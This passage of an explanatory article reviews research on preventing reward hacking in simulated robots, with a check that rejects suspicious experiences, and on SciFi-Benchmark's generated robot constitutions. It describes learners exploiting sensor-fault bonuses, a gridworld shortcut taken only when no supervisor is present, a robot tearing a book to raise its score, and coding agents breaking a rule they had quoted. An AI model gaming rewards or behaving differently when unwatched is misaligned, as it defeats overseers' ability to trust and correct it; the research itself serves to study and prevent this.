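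$$\hat G=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{n}Q(s_n,a_n)$$

When the reward from a new experience is close to the prediction, the robot learns from it as usual. Otherwise the program makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, using the new experience for only one of them. It then scores the resulting policies with the current $\hat G$. If the copy that used the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and resets the environment.

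The copies need many training steps because a single step barely changes the policy, so the comparison shows almost nothing. By the time ordinary learning has changed the policy, the robot's own estimates have already shifted in favour of the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies with faulty sensors. A four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for moving forward, but a hard landing at speed triggered a bonus of ten times the contact force, or at least 4,000 per step, to imitate an overloaded motion sensor. A running robot called HalfCheetah received a similar bonus when its front end dipped close to the ground at high speed, to imitate a downward-facing sensor that overestimated its speed. A simple robot arm could earn a one-time 50 points by holding a hidden button.

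Over ten runs per task, robots using the new method performed about as well as robots trained on the correct reward, while ordinary learners pursued the bonuses. Training took longer:

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 75 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Ant | 68 minutes | 206 minutes |
| HalfCheetah | 65 minutes | 272 minutes |

A simpler method did almost as well on these robots. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training on random movements, then let the robot learn from the model's predictions without any check. This worked as well as training on the correct reward in all three robot tasks and in two of four gridworlds. The sensor-fault results therefore show that a reward model trained on clean data can prevent reward hacking, but they are weak evidence that the check helps.

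Better evidence for the check comes from a gridworld in which taking a shortcut lowers the reward only when a supervisor is present. Nine of ten runs without the check did worse than the worst run trained on the correct reward, but adding the check brought performance level with training on the correct reward.

Whether the method would protect the book depends on what the reward model learns from intact books. If the model learns that a shelved book earns 1, a torn book that earns 2 triggers a check. But if it learns that each filled location earns 1, it predicts the 2 correctly and the robot learns from the tear without a check. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of the CoastRunners boat. If the model has already learned to assign value to the boat's repeated rewards, the check won't reject policies that exploit them.

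All these tests were simulated. The check limits what the robot learns but doesn't stop it from trying harmful actions, so a physical robot would have to tear a book before the program could reject the experience. The program then resets the environment, which would mean finding another copy of the book.

### Written rules for robots

A robot directed by a language model can also be given rules in words. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) generated more than 13,000 such rules from science fiction. They asked a language model to recall moments in 824 films, series, novels and science books where a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation, the original decision and some alternatives, then wrote rules that would prevent the bad choices.

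The researchers combined the rules into lists they call constitutions. In one procedure, the model considered one rule at a time and rejected it if it raised ethical problems or overlapped with a more important rule. To build a list of 128 rules, the model kept about 6% of those it considered. In another procedure, the model looked for problems in a rule and rewrote it, up to ten times. One rule, derived from the play *R.U.R.*, allowed violence against humans in immediate self-defence, and the rewriting removed that exception.

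To measure alignment, three people labelled 264 possible answers to 51 questions as desirable or undesirable. The main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged whether each answer broke the constitution, and the score is the share of its judgments that matched the people's:

| Rules given to the model | Normal prompt | Prompt that swaps good and bad |
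|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, rewritten once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, rewritten ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The decisions in the original stories matched people's judgments only 21.2% of the time.

The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% overstates the benefit of rules. Without a constitution, the researchers had to ask whether an answer was desirable, which they consider harder than asking whether it breaks a rule. They also tested 182 constitutions on the same answers, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck. A rewritten version of Asimov's laws scored highest under the normal prompt, beating the original laws by nine answers out of 189. The generated rules did much better when the prompt tried to corrupt the model's judgment, but that list is about 309,000 characters long, which slows the model down and makes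 the list hard for a person to review.

Judging an answer is also much easier than acting. The benchmark describes the situation and supplies the options, whereas a robot has to recognise from camera images that a rule applies, think of a suitable action, carry it out and notice if it goes wrong. The coding agents that broke a rule they had just quoted could presumably have passed a test on that rule.

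Sermanet and colleagues did not run a robot in this study, though they cite earlier work by Ahn and colleagues in which a language model controlling robots criticised its own plans using handwritten rules. The study's constitutions also did well on a separate benchmark based on real images and hospital injury reports, but that benchmark also tests judgment rather than movement.

A rule against damaging books would very probably lead a language model to reject the plan to cut one into three. A rule with different wording might not. One of the generated rules is to "seek to preserve knowledge and understanding", which the plan could satisfy because the three pieces still contain every page. If the library also lets the robot search for higher-scoring programs, the model could check each one against the rules before it runs, but the search would still favour any damaging program the model missed.
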